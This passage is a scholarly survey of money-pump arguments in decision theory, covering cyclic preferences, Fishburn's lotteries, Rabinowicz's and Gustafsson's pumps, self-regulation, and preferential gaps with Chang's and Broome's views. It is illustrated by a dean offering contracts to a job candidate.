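|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A⁻, B | C | No, she prefers B to C | Permitted |
| B | C | A, A⁻ | No, she prefers C to both | Permitted |
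| C | A, A⁻ | B | No, she prefers both to B | Permitted |
| A⁻ | B | A, C | Yes, she prefers A to B | Ruled out |

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that she prefers C to A⁻. A would still cover A⁻ if she were indifferent between C and A⁻ or had a preferential gap between them. The rule would permit A⁻ only if she preferred A⁻ to C, which would be odd, since she prefers C even to A, which has no fee.

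The Generalized Optimal-Choice Rule, which Schwartz proposed in 1970, is lenient but does not give this result. It permits every option in the smallest groups for which the agent prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it. To find the group that contains A, we have to add C, which she prefers to A, then B, which she prefers to C, and then A⁻, which she prefers to B. The group now contains the whole menu, so the rule permits A⁻. This means she may pay for A while A is on the desk for free. The steps that add A⁻ to the group are the same steps by which the dean led her to it in the sequence of trades.

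The Uncovered-Choice Rule avoids this, but it makes the candidate's permission to keep A depend on B. She must swap if A and C are the only contracts available, but she may keep A if the dean adds B, which she likes less than A. There is some case for this, since C's advantage over A counts for less when she prefers A to B and B to C. A football team might similarly excuse a loss by pointing out that it beat a team that beat the winner. But someone who says "I prefer C to A" and keeps A when she could have C for free needs to explain why, and the rule provides an explanation only if she accepts this way of comparing options.

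### A lottery that nothing beats

Levy suggested that an agent might choose from the cycle at random. Fishburn gives a reason for doing so. He thinks there is no obvious sensible choice among three options that form a cycle, but a person can also consider lotteries over them. There may be a lottery to which she prefers no alternative. Fishburn credits this result to Germain Kreweras, who published it in 1961.

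Fishburn's theory replaces the utility u(p) of a single lottery with a number φ(p, q) for each pair of lotteries. The agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is greater than zero. The function φ is *skew-symmetric*, which means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so swapping the lotteries reverses the sign. It is also *bilinear*, which means that one can calculate it by averaging over the possible results of both lotteries:

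φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y), summed over all outcomes x and y.

In general, φ allows cyclic preferences, but there can be none in the special case of expected utility theory, where φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

Suppose the candidate's three preferences are equally strong, so that φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1. Let p be a lottery that gives each contract a chance of one third. Comparing it with A gives

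φ(p, A) = ⅓ × φ(A, A) + ⅓ × φ(B, A) + ⅓ × φ(C, A) = ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0.

So she is indifferent between the lottery and contract A. The same calculation gives zero for B and C. Because φ is an average, it is also zero for every other lottery over the three contracts, so she prefers none of them to p. No other lottery has this property. If a lottery gives A, B and C the chances a, b and c, she prefers A to it unless c ≥ b, B to it unless a ≥ c, and C to it unless b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if the chances are equal.

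If the preferences differ in strength, the chances change. Each option's chance is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. An example of Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, has this pattern. A hundred delegates vote on budget proposals, and the majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The unbeaten mixture consists of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. (There is also a fourth proposal, which gets no share.)

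Such a mixture exists for any finite number of options. We can treat φ as the winnings in a game between two players who each pick an option. The minimax theorem then guarantees a lottery that at least ties on average against anything the other player picks. For a cycle of three, Fishburn needs only two assumptions about preferences over lotteries, continuity and convexity. Continuity means that if she prefers p to q and q to r, some lottery between p and r is as good to her as q. Convexity means, roughly, that if she prefers p to both q and r, she prefers p to any lottery between q and r. Economists still use his theory to model individuals. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) proves that a certain kind of market equilibrium exists whenever all participants have preferences of this form.

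Suppose that every lottery over the three contracts is available. The Maximization Rule, which permitted none of the three contracts on their own, now permits the equal lottery. It still doesn't permit the candidate to keep A, because she prefers C to A. She must exchange A for a ticket in the equal lottery, even though she likes the two equally. But she could have kept the ticket if she had started with it. So the claim that keeping is never choice-worthy in a cycle is true of the three contracts but not of this lottery over them.

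Brandl and Brandt use this result against the money pump. They say the exploiter never offers the full range of mixtures. An agent who could choose from that range would pick her favourite mixture and "would not be tempted to exchange it" for any other outcome.

This is true only within limits. The candidate is indifferent between her ticket and contract A, so the dean can tempt her by offering A with a small bonus, which was not among the mixtures she chose from. If she judges each trade in isolation, she accepts and is back in the cycle, where the dean can recover the bonus through later fees. The lottery also ends with a single job, whereas a nation can leave its budget divided among several proposals. If the draw gives her A and the other contracts are still available, she prefers C again, so the lottery is a stable choice only before the draw, or if the draw is final.

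### The preferences or the rule

When the Maximization Rule permits no option, either the preferences or the rule may be at fault. Rationality cannot require that we follow the rule for every menu. Someone who always prefers more money to less, and who can have any whole number of dollars she names, also has no permitted option, even though her preferences are not cyclic.

A defender of the rule can restrict it to finite menus, where it does separate agents with cyclic preferences from those without. Brandl and Brandt note that with finitely many alternatives, there is always an option to which the agent prefers no other if and only if her preferences contain no cycles. But they also point out that continuity and convexity can guarantee such an option when all mixtures are available. The candidate's preferences are the same whether or not the dean sells lottery tickets, but the rule permits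 nothing without the tickets and something with them. Whether the rule permits any option therefore depends on the menu as well as on her preferences.

Herlitz (2020), in *Non-transitive better than relations and rational choice*, thinks we should sometimes change the rule. His subject is betterness rather than preference. He argues that if the reasons for a moral view are compelling enough, and the view implies that "better than" is not transitive, we should revise how we decide rather than the view. Someone with good reasons for each preference in a cycle, such as the committed democrat who prefers whatever the majority prefers, can give the same reply. Telling her that she has chosen an option while preferring another won't persuade her, because she denies that this is always a mistake.

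The reply is weaker for someone who has no such reasons. If her preferences are only dispositions to choose one thing over another, a rule that lets her ignore them whenever a third option appears removes much of what made them preferences. The single-choice argument then has some force, but it depends on a view about what preferences are for, and a defender of cycles can consistently reject that view.

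Paying a fee is much harder to defend. The Uncovered-Choice Rule lets the candidate take any of the three contracts, but it forbids her to pay $20 for A when she could have A for free. Anyone who uses this rule to defend cyclic preferences therefore accepts that the candidate should not pay in a single choice. The dean's best chance of collecting a fee is to make his offers one after another, so that she can no longer get A for free by the time he asks for the money.

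## Declining by foresight, and the pumps designed to defeat it

The dean's three-step pump works on a myopic candidate, who treats each offer as the only one she will get. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who knows every offer in advance and may refuse each one can protect himself: "Seeing what is in store for him, he may well reject the offer". Rabinowicz, who quotes this remark in his 2000 article, called it the modern view and said that few people still thought cyclic preferences exploitable. Schick was right about the standard pump, but other pumps work on a candidate who knows everything the dean will do.

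### Working backwards from the last offer

Backward induction makes Schick's idea precise. The candidate works out what she would do at the last offer, uses that to work out what she would do at the offer before it, and so on back to the present. She still prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, A⁻ to B, and C to A⁻.

| Offer | Where accepting leads | Where declining leads | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
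| Third: B for A⁻ | A⁻ | B | Accept |
| Second: C for B | A⁻, since she would accept the third offer | C | Decline |
| First: A for C | C, since she would decline the second offer | A | Accept |

So she swaps A for C, the assistant professorship, and refuses the second trade. The dean charges only for the third trade, so she has paid nothing, and she prefers C to A.

People usually describe the foresight reply a little differently. In Dougherty's version, the ice-cream customer refuses the first trade because she thinks accepting it would eventually cost her all her money. But the first trade is harmless if she would refuse a later one anyway. The candidate would refuse the first trade only if she preferred A⁻ to C. In that case, accepting the first trade would lead her to accept the second and end up with A⁻, so she would keep A.

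Rabinowicz explains why no pump of this kind, however long, can exploit her. She can keep what she has by refusing the first trade, and she correctly predicts where she will end up if she accepts it. So she accepts only if she prefers that outcome to what she already has.

Her prediction about the third offer relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a choice node depends only on the parts of the tree she can still reach from there. At the third offer she holds B and can no longer get A without a fee. It is therefore irrelevant that she once held A, and she should choose between B and A⁻ as if the tree had started at that point. A defender of resolute choice, who thinks one should stick to an adopted plan, would disagree.

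Schick's defence also depends on what the dean does after a refusal. In the standard pump he makes no more offers, so a candidate who refuses the first trade keeps A for good. Dougherty points out that the foresight reply fails if refusing no longer guarantees keeping A.

### An exploiter who asks again

In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump without that guarantee. The dean makes exactly three offers. If the candidate accepts one, the dean moves on to the next trade in the series, and if she refuses, he repeats the offer. Rabinowicz's original version charges a fee for every trade, but the pump needs a fee only for the last.

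The ending depends only on how many trades she accepts:

| Trades accepted | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ends with | A | C | B | A⁻ |

She prefers each ending to the one on its left, and each additional trade moves her ending one place to the right. She would therefore accept the last offer whatever she held. At the second offer, she knows she will accept the last one, so she accepts this one too. At the first offer, she predicts that she will accept both of the others. Accepting leads to three trades and A⁻, and refusing leads to two trades and B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts all three trades and pays to end up with the contract she started with.

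She could have kept A by refusing three times, but a single refusal does not help her if she expects to accept the next two offers. Rabinowicz proves that the scheme works for cycles and series of any length, provided the fees never reverse her preferences.

This pump's weakness is its questionable use of backward induction. To decide about the first offer, the candidate has to predict what she would do after refusing it. But refusing would be irrational according to backward induction. So if she did refuse, she would have evidence that she does not always choose rationally, and she might doubt that she would at the next two offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational actions might become a bad habit.

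Gustafsson shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would refuse the other two and end with C, and that if she refused it, she would accept the other two and end with B. She prefers B to C, so she should refuse the first offer. The later lapse she predicts would therefore occur only after an irrational choice, and her predictions are consistent with her behaving rationally as long as she has made no mistake. She ends with B and pays no fee, although she likes B less than the contract she came with.

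Rabinowicz's partial answer is that if the series is short and the agent is firmly convinced of her own rationality, she can explain away a past lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty replies that this does not cover agents who are less sure of themselves, since a single lapse may shake their confidence. He also thinks the problem arises before the first offer. An agent who imagines having irrationally refused twice may think the best explanation would be that she tends to choose irrationally, and so may not predict that she would choose rationally at the third offer.

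Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of mistakenly saying that only the last choice lies beyond an irrational move. But in the 2000 article, Rabinowicz makes this remark about the standard pump, where it is true, before introducing the pump with repeated offers. The criticism of the repeated offers still stands.

### Paying the dean to stop

The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published in 2020, avoids this difficulty. The candidate again starts with A. The dean says that for $20 he will let her keep A and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A.

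| Step | Accept, and the offers end | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | Go on to step 2 |
| 2 | B | Go on to step 3 |
| 3 | C | Keep A |

At step 3 she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At step 2 she would know that refusing B leads to C, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. At step 1 she therefore knows that refusing to pay leads to B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she pays the dean $20 to stop making them. He takes no risk, because he never has to part with B or C.

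At every step, backward induction recommends a choice that ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems *BI-terminating*. They can defend the recommendation in these problems without assuming that the agent stays rational after an irrational choice. They assume only that she is rational at any step she can reach without choosing irrationally, and that at such a step she trusts herself to be rational at any later steps she can reach in the same way.

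The proof has two parts. The first shows that she cannot reach step 3 without an irrational choice. Suppose she could. At step 2 she would then expect to take C at step 3. But she prefers B to C, so it would be irrational to refuse B, as she must to reach step 3.

Now suppose that she could reach step 2 without an irrational choice. Going on from there to step 3 would be irrational, as just shown, so she would take B. She would expect this at step 1, and she prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing A⁻ would be irrational. This again contradicts the supposition. Refusing to pay at step 1 is therefore irrational.

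Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that the assumptions allow paying to be rational, in answer to the suspicion that it is irrational too and that the agent therefore has no rational choice. Paying is clearly rational if she expects to take B after refusing, as she well might.

This proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers, because the candidate has two more choices to make after accepting the first offer. If accepting was irrational, she might choose badly afterwards and end with C, as in Gustafsson's example, so nobody can show that accepting is better than refusing. In the Upfront Money Pump, she has no choices left once she has paid, and she knows exactly what she will get.

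Rabinowicz had thought such a pump impossible. In 2001 he described the BI-terminating tree in which an agent with cyclic preferences misses the improvement from A to A⁺, but he held that exploiting her would require a different kind of tree. The Upfront Money Pump reverses his example by replacing the benefit for refusing the last offer with a fee for accepting the first.

The same method works for longer cycles. If the agent prefers A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃ and so on up to Aₙ, and prefers Aₙ to A₁, the dean first asks for a fee to let her keep A₁. If she refuses, he offers A₂, A₃ and the rest in order. She would take each of these rather than wait for the next, so she pays the fee.

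The fee can also be very large. Suppose that the candidate would always pay one cent more for the preferred of two neighbouring options in her cycle, however much both cost. The dean draws up a list of 100,000,002 offers. Counting back from the last, they are C for one cent, B for two cents, A for three cents, C for four cents, and so on to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. At every point she would accept rather than wait, so she immediately pays over a million dollars for a contract she could have kept for free. Few people would keep the same preferences through losses of that size. But Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on a large loss, because he thinks that paying any amount for what one could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality.

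Not everyone has noticed that the foresight reply fails. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) restated the Upfront Money Pump in one-syllable words. He remarked that the point "has not quite caught on yet" and cited Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick as examples of people who had missed it.

### Whether she could have secured contract A

The objection that the agent cannot secure A applies here too. At step 1 the candidate can secure A⁻ by paying, but she cannot secure A, because that would take two further refusals that she knows she won't make. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational for someone with her preferences, and again blames the preferences. Someone who ranked A over B and B over C would refuse C at step 3, B at step 2 and the fee at step 1, without needing any control over her later choices.

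One way to defend the candidate is to compare her choices at different times to choices made by different people. Brian Hedden points to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two rational players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Rabinowicz's example is a married couple who share property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. An exploiter lets the wife trade A for B, the husband trade B for C, and the wife pay to trade C for A. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, but together they have paid to get back what they started with. Rabinowicz concludes that spouses, or one person at different times, can fail to coordinate without any single decision being irrational.

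Gustafsson replies that a Prisoner's Dilemma requires players with different preferences. The candidate has the same preferences at every step and knows what she has already done, so she should have no trouble coordinating with herself. This is a good answer to the comparison with the couple, who lose money because they disagree. Disagreement can't explain the candidate's loss, so the likely cause is the cycle in her preferences.

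Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps work only on a "disunified" agent, one who decides about each offer separately even if she foresees her later decisions. Someone who made a single decision about the whole series could choose a path that avoids A⁻. But deciding that way can be inconvenient, and it may be impossible for someone who can't commit herself that far ahead. Rabinowicz therefore treats the argument only as conditional advice: if you are going to decide about each offer as it comes, you had better not have cyclic preferences.

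### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed proposed in 2017 that an agent with cyclic preferences could protect herself by *self-regulation*. Where she can, she avoids any option that might lead, through rationally permitted choices, to an outcome she would not have chosen if offered all the available outcomes at once. In the Upfront Money Pump, the Uncovered-Choice Rule forbids choosing A⁻ when A, B and C are also available. So she refuses to pay at step 1, takes B at step 2 and loses no money.

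Gustafsson's main objection is that the proof by contradiction still applies to the agent. She prefers A⁻ to B and knows that refusing A⁻ will lead to B, so refusing is irrational. Ahmed replies that even if refusing is irrational, she avoids exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking whether cyclic preferences can be rational.

But the proof assumes that she should compare A⁻ with the ending she predicts, which a self-regulating agent refuses to do. Decision-Tree Separability doesn't settle the matter either, since A is still reachable at step 1 and she may take it into account. Ahmed also suggests that she should choose an option that, given her predicted later choices, leads to an ending she would have chosen from the full menu. Gustafsson replies that this is basically self-regulation again and so assumes what is in dispute. One could make a similar complaint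 about using the proof against her.

Gustafsson therefore adds the Self-Regulation Money Pump, in which even an agent who follows Ahmed's rule loses money. He uses two independent chance events, which a single die roll can replace. The candidate starts with a lottery ticket that gives her A on a roll of 1 or 2, B on 3 or 4, and C on 5 or 6. Before the roll, the dean promises to make no further offers if she pays one fee. If she refuses, then after the roll he offers to swap the contract she has won for the one she prefers to it, for two fees. A⁻⁻ is contract A less two fees, and likewise for the others.

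| Roll | She refuses both offers | She pays one fee before the roll | She refuses the first offer and accepts the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A⁻ | C⁻⁻ |
| 3 or 4 | B | B⁻ | A⁻⁻ |
| 5 or 6 | C | C⁻ | B⁻⁻ |

Assume that two fees are too small to change how she ranks the contracts. Then she would accept the swap after the roll, whichever contract she had won, and she knows this in advance. If she refuses the first offer, she will have an equal chance of each contract and pay two fees. If she accepts it, she will have the same chances and pay only one fee. So she accepts, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing both offers.

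Self-regulation does not help here. Given what she would do after the roll, she can end up only with the results in the last two columns. She would not have chosen either from the full menu, since she prefers the free ticket to both, but Ahmed's rule requires her to avoid such results only if she can.

This pump assumes that when two tickets give equal chances of the same contracts, she prefers the one with the smaller fee. She might instead compare the tickets roll by roll. For every roll, she prefers the result in the last column to the result in the first, so by this method she should prefer paying two fees to keeping the free ticket. Gustafsson notes that she can't consistently accept both methods while keeping her preferences over the contracts. This gives him a further argument against the cycle, because both methods seem reasonable and an agent who follows expected utility theory can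 use both without contradiction.

### Minding the payment itself

The candidate might also dislike paying for something she could have kept. Perhaps she generally prefers A⁻ to B, but prefers B to getting A⁻ when she could have kept A. She would then refuse the fee in the Upfront Money Pump and take B. Schick suggested this defence too.

Gustafsson answers with his Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which limits how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes. He holds that rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between A⁻ and A⁻-when-she-could-have-kept-A, so she may not treat them as different outcomes.

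Rationality may not require this indifference. A person who minds being made a fool of might reasonably accept a slightly worse job to avoid it. If she may rationally care about the payment in this way, she can keep her cyclic preferences and still refuse to pay the dean.

### A pump without predictions

Dougherty's "deluxe" pump does not require the agent to predict what she will do later. In the example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has one pint of each. The seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small payment, then chocolate for her strawberry, then vanilla for her chocolate. She may refuse any of these trades and still receive the other offers.

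The table gives her final pints of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate, in that order.

| What she does later | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses the first trade |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both later trades | 1, 1, 1, less the payment | 2, 0, 1 |
| Accepts only the second trade | 0, 1, 2, less the payment | 1, 0, 2 |
| Accepts only the third trade | 1, 2, 0, less the payment | 2, 1, 0 |
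| Refuses both later trades | 0, 2, 1, less the payment | 1, 1, 1 |

In every row, accepting the first trade gives her one more pint of strawberry and one less of vanilla, and costs her the payment. She prefers this exchange, so she should accept the trade no matter what she does later. The same reasoning applies to the other two trades. She therefore accepts all three and ends up with what she had at the start, less the payment. She foresees this, but refusing the first trade would only leave her with an extra pint of vanilla instead of one of strawberry.

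This is a *dominance* argument, because accepting is better whatever else happens. It avoids the dispute about trusting one's future rationality, but its scope is narrower because it works only if Jones has the same preferences between flavours however much of each she holds. Dougherty admits that his argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but orderly once she has two or more. It also doesn't apply to the dean's candidate, who can't hold three posts at once.

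The argument also requires that no choice affects the others. If accepting the first trade would cause Jones to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right and refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her choices don't change her later preferences and that she chooses solely on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that an early choice might make her less rational, and she might then turn down a trade just because she prefers to accept it. Their example is far-fetched, but it shows that Dougherty also has to assume something about how Jones would choose later. Dougherty presents his pump as a complement to the one with repeated offers, for readers who accept dominance reasoning but doubt backward induction.

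### What the Upfront Money Pump assumes

In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate can decline at every step, and she would keep A if she declined all three times. But refusing the fee does not get her A, because she would then take B at step 2, or C if she reached step 3. Since she is rationally required to pay, this is a forcing money pump, even though no one compels her to trade.

Gustafsson's argument from this pump to the irrationality of cyclic preferences rests on six assumptions:

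- The agent uses backward induction at every step she can reach without an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept by refusing every offer (the Principle of Unexploitability).
- Anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would give up at least something to get it (Unidimensional Continuity of Preference).
- What is rational at a given step depends only on what the agent can still reach (Decision-Tree Separability).
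- Someone could possibly offer her the options in this order.
- If certain preferences force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation (the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability).

He also stipulates that she knows all the offers, that every plan is available to her at every step, and that her preferences do not change. Some critics object to the last condition, because people are free to revise their preferences. Gustafsson answers that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape the dean, the argument against them has succeeded.

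Without Decision-Tree Separability, she could refuse C at step 3 because she had planned to keep A, and refusing the fee at step 1 might then get her A. The reasoning also depends on a strict preference at every step. If she had a preferential gap between C and A, she could not predict which of them she would choose at step 3, so she could not begin the chain of predictions that leads her to pay.

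## Incomplete preferences and losses the agent may refuse

Suppose the dean's next candidate has a preferential gap instead of cyclic preferences. Contract B still pays $500 more than contract A for a lower rank, but she can't say whether the higher rank is worth $500 to her. She would prefer A if B paid at most $300 more, and B if it paid at least $900 more. For any difference in between, she neither prefers one contract to the other nor is indifferent between them. For simplicity, suppose that only the first year's pay matters.

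### Why a small fee leaves the gap open

If the dean charges $20 for contract A, it becomes A⁻, and B's lead in pay grows from $500 to $520. That is still well within the range where she can't decide, so she has a gap between A⁻ and B too, although she prefers A to A⁻. A fee of $400 or more would close the gap, because B would then pay at least $900 more and she would prefer it. A candidate who was indifferent between A and B, by contrast, would value the rank at exactly $500, so a fee of one cent on A would make her prefer B.

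Gustafsson builds this difference into his definition of a gap by stipulating that if an agent has a gap between two options, at least one of them has a souring that leaves the gap open. If every souring of either option gave the agent a preference between them, he would treat the agent as indifferent between the original options. He also makes the substantive assumption that a gap which survives a souring on one side survives some souring on the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and if that perplexity remains despite a small loss on one side, it should also remain despite a small loss on the other. The candidate's gap fits this assumption, since taking $20 off B would reduce its lead to $480, which is also inside the range. A possible exception is someone who cannot compare existing with never having existed, because there seems to be no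 slightly worse version of never having existed. Gustafsson sets this case aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that the agent's own decisions could have.

John Broome has proposed a different test, on which two things are equally good if neither is better and whatever is better or worse than one is also better or worse than the other. Contracts A and B would fail the corresponding test for indifference, because the agent prefers A to A⁻ but doesn't prefer B to A⁻. Gustafsson doesn't define indifference this way because it would help to make preferences transitive by definition, and he wants to argue that they should be transitive.

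People sometimes say they are "indifferent" when they have what Gustafsson calls a gap. In an example he takes from Restle, someone says she is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston that costs $1. Yet she prefers the free trip to Boston to the one that costs $1. Gustafsson argues that if her indifference persists when one option is made slightly worse, it has the same problem as a gap, whatever she calls it.

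### Two swaps she may make or refuse

The dean now offers this candidate B for A and then, only if she accepts, A⁻ for B. These offers come from Gustafsson's example of a non-forcing pump, which he calls the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits to Ruth Chang's *Introduction* (1997), the opening essay of a collection on whether one can compare different values.

She would not be irrational to accept or refuse either offer on its own. But if she accepts both, she will have paid $20 to end up with the contract she started with.

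Suppose she tosses a fair coin at each offer. The last column shows what the dean's university gains or loses in the first year, compared with leaving her on contract A.

| What she does | She ends with | Chance | Result for the dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | A | ½ | $0 |
| Swaps once, then refuses | B | ¼ | −$500 |
| Makes both swaps | A⁻ | ¼ | +$20 |

The dean loses $120 on average. He gains $20 when she hands B back and loses $500 when she keeps it, so he profits on average only if she is more than 25 times as likely to hand it back as to keep it. Raising the fee doesn't help. If she decides by coin toss, he would need to charge at least $500 to break even, but once the fee reaches $400 she is no longer torn and keeps B.

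A fruit seller who doesn't care whether he ends up with the apple or the orange could do better than the dean. He risks nothing by offering the same two swaps, and he collects a quarter of his fee on average from a customer who decides by tossing a coin. So Gustafsson's doubts about non-forcing pumps as exploitation schemes apply more to the dean than to the fruit seller.

The fruit seller could also keep making offers. After the orange he offers the apple for a total of one cent, then the orange for a total of two cents, then the apple for three. Each new offer is only a cent worse than the last, so if the customer's gap depends only on the difference in price, she never comes to prefer refusing. Her preferences then don't limit how much she may pay. But if she tosses a coin each time to decide and he leaves after her first refusal, her average loss is half a cent, even if he is willing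 to go on for ever.

Foresight helps less here than against the standard pump, because the candidate can't predict what she would do at the second offer. Gustafsson still thinks looking ahead matters. Peterson argued in 2007 that the first swap must be permissible because the two options are on a par. Gustafsson objects that this treats the first offer as a plain choice between A and B, as a myopic agent would. In fact, the candidate is choosing between A and a position from which she might take either B or A⁻. She prefers neither to A, and A⁻ is worse than A. This gives her a reason for caution, which Gustafsson develops into a principle.

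### Whether an avoidable loss counts against the preferences

The candidate violates the Principle of Unexploitability if she knows about both offers in advance and makes both swaps, even though neither swap goes against her preferences. Gustafsson also accepts Broome's broader claim that making both choices in a two-step tree of this kind is irrational even if walking away would not have left her with A.

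A candidate who put any definite price on the rank could not lose in this way. If she valued it at $500 or less, she would prefer B to A⁻ and refuse the second swap. If she valued it at more than $500, she would refuse the first. So only agents with a gap can lose this way, whereas a compelled exchange can make either kind of agent lose. This is the best reason to treat the loss as an objection to having a gap.

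But Preferential Invulnerability rules out only preferences that force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. These preferences don't, because she can keep A at the first step, or B at the second, without going against anything she prefers. Gustafsson notes that some further requirement of rationality might forbid one of the swaps, and that the agent could obey it without conflict. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, every refusal goes against a strict preference.

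A critic of gaps might rewrite the principle so that it also rules out preferences that merely *allow* a violation. Whether the candidate's preferences allow one depends on what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Rational Decomposition. On this principle, if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes a series of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices is irrational. If one of the two swaps was irrational, a rational candidate with a gap would not make both, so the pump does not work against her. If neither swap was irrational, then either her preferences or beliefs were irrational, or losing the $20 was not irrational. The critic can therefore fault the gap only by insisting that it was irrational to make both swaps even though neither swap was irrational by itself.

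Gustafsson argues that the first swap is irrational. Under Decision-Tree Separability, the second is not, because the agent can no longer get contract A by then. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he had held that the first swap is irrational because the agent goes on to make the second, and that it would have been permissible if she had kept B. He gave up this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what the agent happens to do later.

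The argument for Rational Decomposition is that an agent makes each choice at a particular time. If a requirement ruled out the pair of swaps but neither swap individually, there would be no time at which it could guide her away from completing the pair. If it did guide her away at the second offer, the second swap would be irrational and the principle would hold.

Rabinowicz proposes a counter-example that treats a gap as indecision between several complete rankings. In the candidate's case, one ranking might value the higher rank at $400 and another at $800. Swapping A for B makes sense if the rank is worth $400, because B is then better than A. Swapping B for A⁻ makes sense if the rank is worth $800, because A⁻ is then better than B. But every ranking puts A above A⁻, so none of them supports making both swaps. Gustafsson answers that this counter-example relies on myopic choice. Rabinowicz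 suggested to him a repair in which the agent is wrongly confident that she will keep B. Gustafsson then relies on his argument about guidance, that the fault in making both swaps still doesn't guide her away from doing so at any moment.

That answer will satisfy only someone who thinks a requirement of rationality must be able to guide a choice. One might use such a requirement simply to assess a series once it is over, and Rabinowicz's example works well for that purpose. It also shows exactly what the mistake is, since the candidate must value the rank at $500 or less to favour the first swap and at $520 or more to favour the second.

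### Comparing, intending and changing one's mind

Chang questions whether anyone can justify a choice between options that they cannot compare. She argues that every comparison is made with respect to some value. The judge of a piano competition, for instance, must choose by musical talent, and cannot defend the choice by saying that the winner played her favourite Chopin. Chang calls the view that all choices are like this "comparativism". If it is true, nobody can justify choosing one of two incomparable options over the other. In the case of the dean's offers, the candidate would then have no justification for either swapping A for B or keeping A. This is harsher than Peterson's view that she may do either.

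But Chang thinks that no two bearers of value are ever incomparable, though she doesn't defend this view there. Two things that seem incomparable may instead be on a par. If the contracts are on a par, the candidate can compare them, and comparativism doesn't rule out a justified choice between them.

Her point about values also suggests how someone might come to make both swaps. The candidate may take B with the salary in mind and then take A⁻ with the title in mind. Each swap is an improvement by the value she had in mind at the time, but in terms of how good the job is overall, the two swaps together do nothing but cost her $20.

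In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) looks for consistency in the agent's intentions. When values are incommensurable, her reasons don't determine which option to choose, but once she forms an intention, rationality requires her to act in line with it. So a candidate who takes B intending to keep it can't consistently accept A⁻ while she still has that intention. On Broome's account, however, she may give up the intention without any reason to, and she can then accept the second swap. She would be safer with a standing rule never to take anything worse than an option she has already declined.

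### A souring of each contract

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the candidate is safe if she refuses the first offer. The Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from Hammond (1988), has no safe first move. B⁻ is contract B less $20, and the candidate has a preferential gap between B⁻ and A as well as between A⁻ and B.

| Route at the first step | Choice at the second step | What she might pay for | Where it was free |
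|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A⁻ or B | A | On the right |
| Right | B⁻ or A | B | On the left |

Whichever route she takes, she reaches a choice where taking the contract with the fee would not be irrational, even though she could have had the same contract without a fee on the other route. Caution at the first step can't help her, because both routes carry the same kind of risk.

This scheme is even worse at exploiting her than the two swaps. If she tosses a coin at both steps, each of the four endings has a chance of one quarter. The dean collects a fee half the time instead of a quarter of the time, but half the time he also has to hand over contract B. He gains $20 if she ends with A⁻, loses $500 with B, loses $480 with B⁻ and breaks even with A, for an average loss of $240. If she started with A, only A⁻ counts as paying for what she could have kept, because B⁻ leaves her with a different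 contract and she doesn't prefer A to it. Gustafsson therefore rejects the scheme for the same reason as Cantwell's three-way set-up. With cyclic preferences, however, every route in Cantwell's tree ended in a fee, whereas this candidate can finish with A or B without paying a fee or acting against any preference.

### Transitivity without completeness

Gaps also weaken the argument that preferences should be transitive. Suppose a candidate prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. This violates transitivity, which requires her to prefer A to C. In the Upfront Money Pump, if she refuses B, she might end up with C, which is worse than B, or A, which is better. So she can't be sure that she would take B, and she has no clear reason to pay the dean to stop.

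*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* concludes that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. The paper contrasts this with another reading of hard cases, such as the choice between careers in law and as a clarinettist. On that reading, it may be that rational preferences must be complete and it is merely indeterminate what they are. The argument then works, because every way of making the preferences precise is complete. If a person violates transitivity on all of them, none contains a gap that would protect her from the money pump. Which reading is right remains an open question, since, as Chang reports, Broome has argued that apparent incomparability may come from the vagueness of words like "better".

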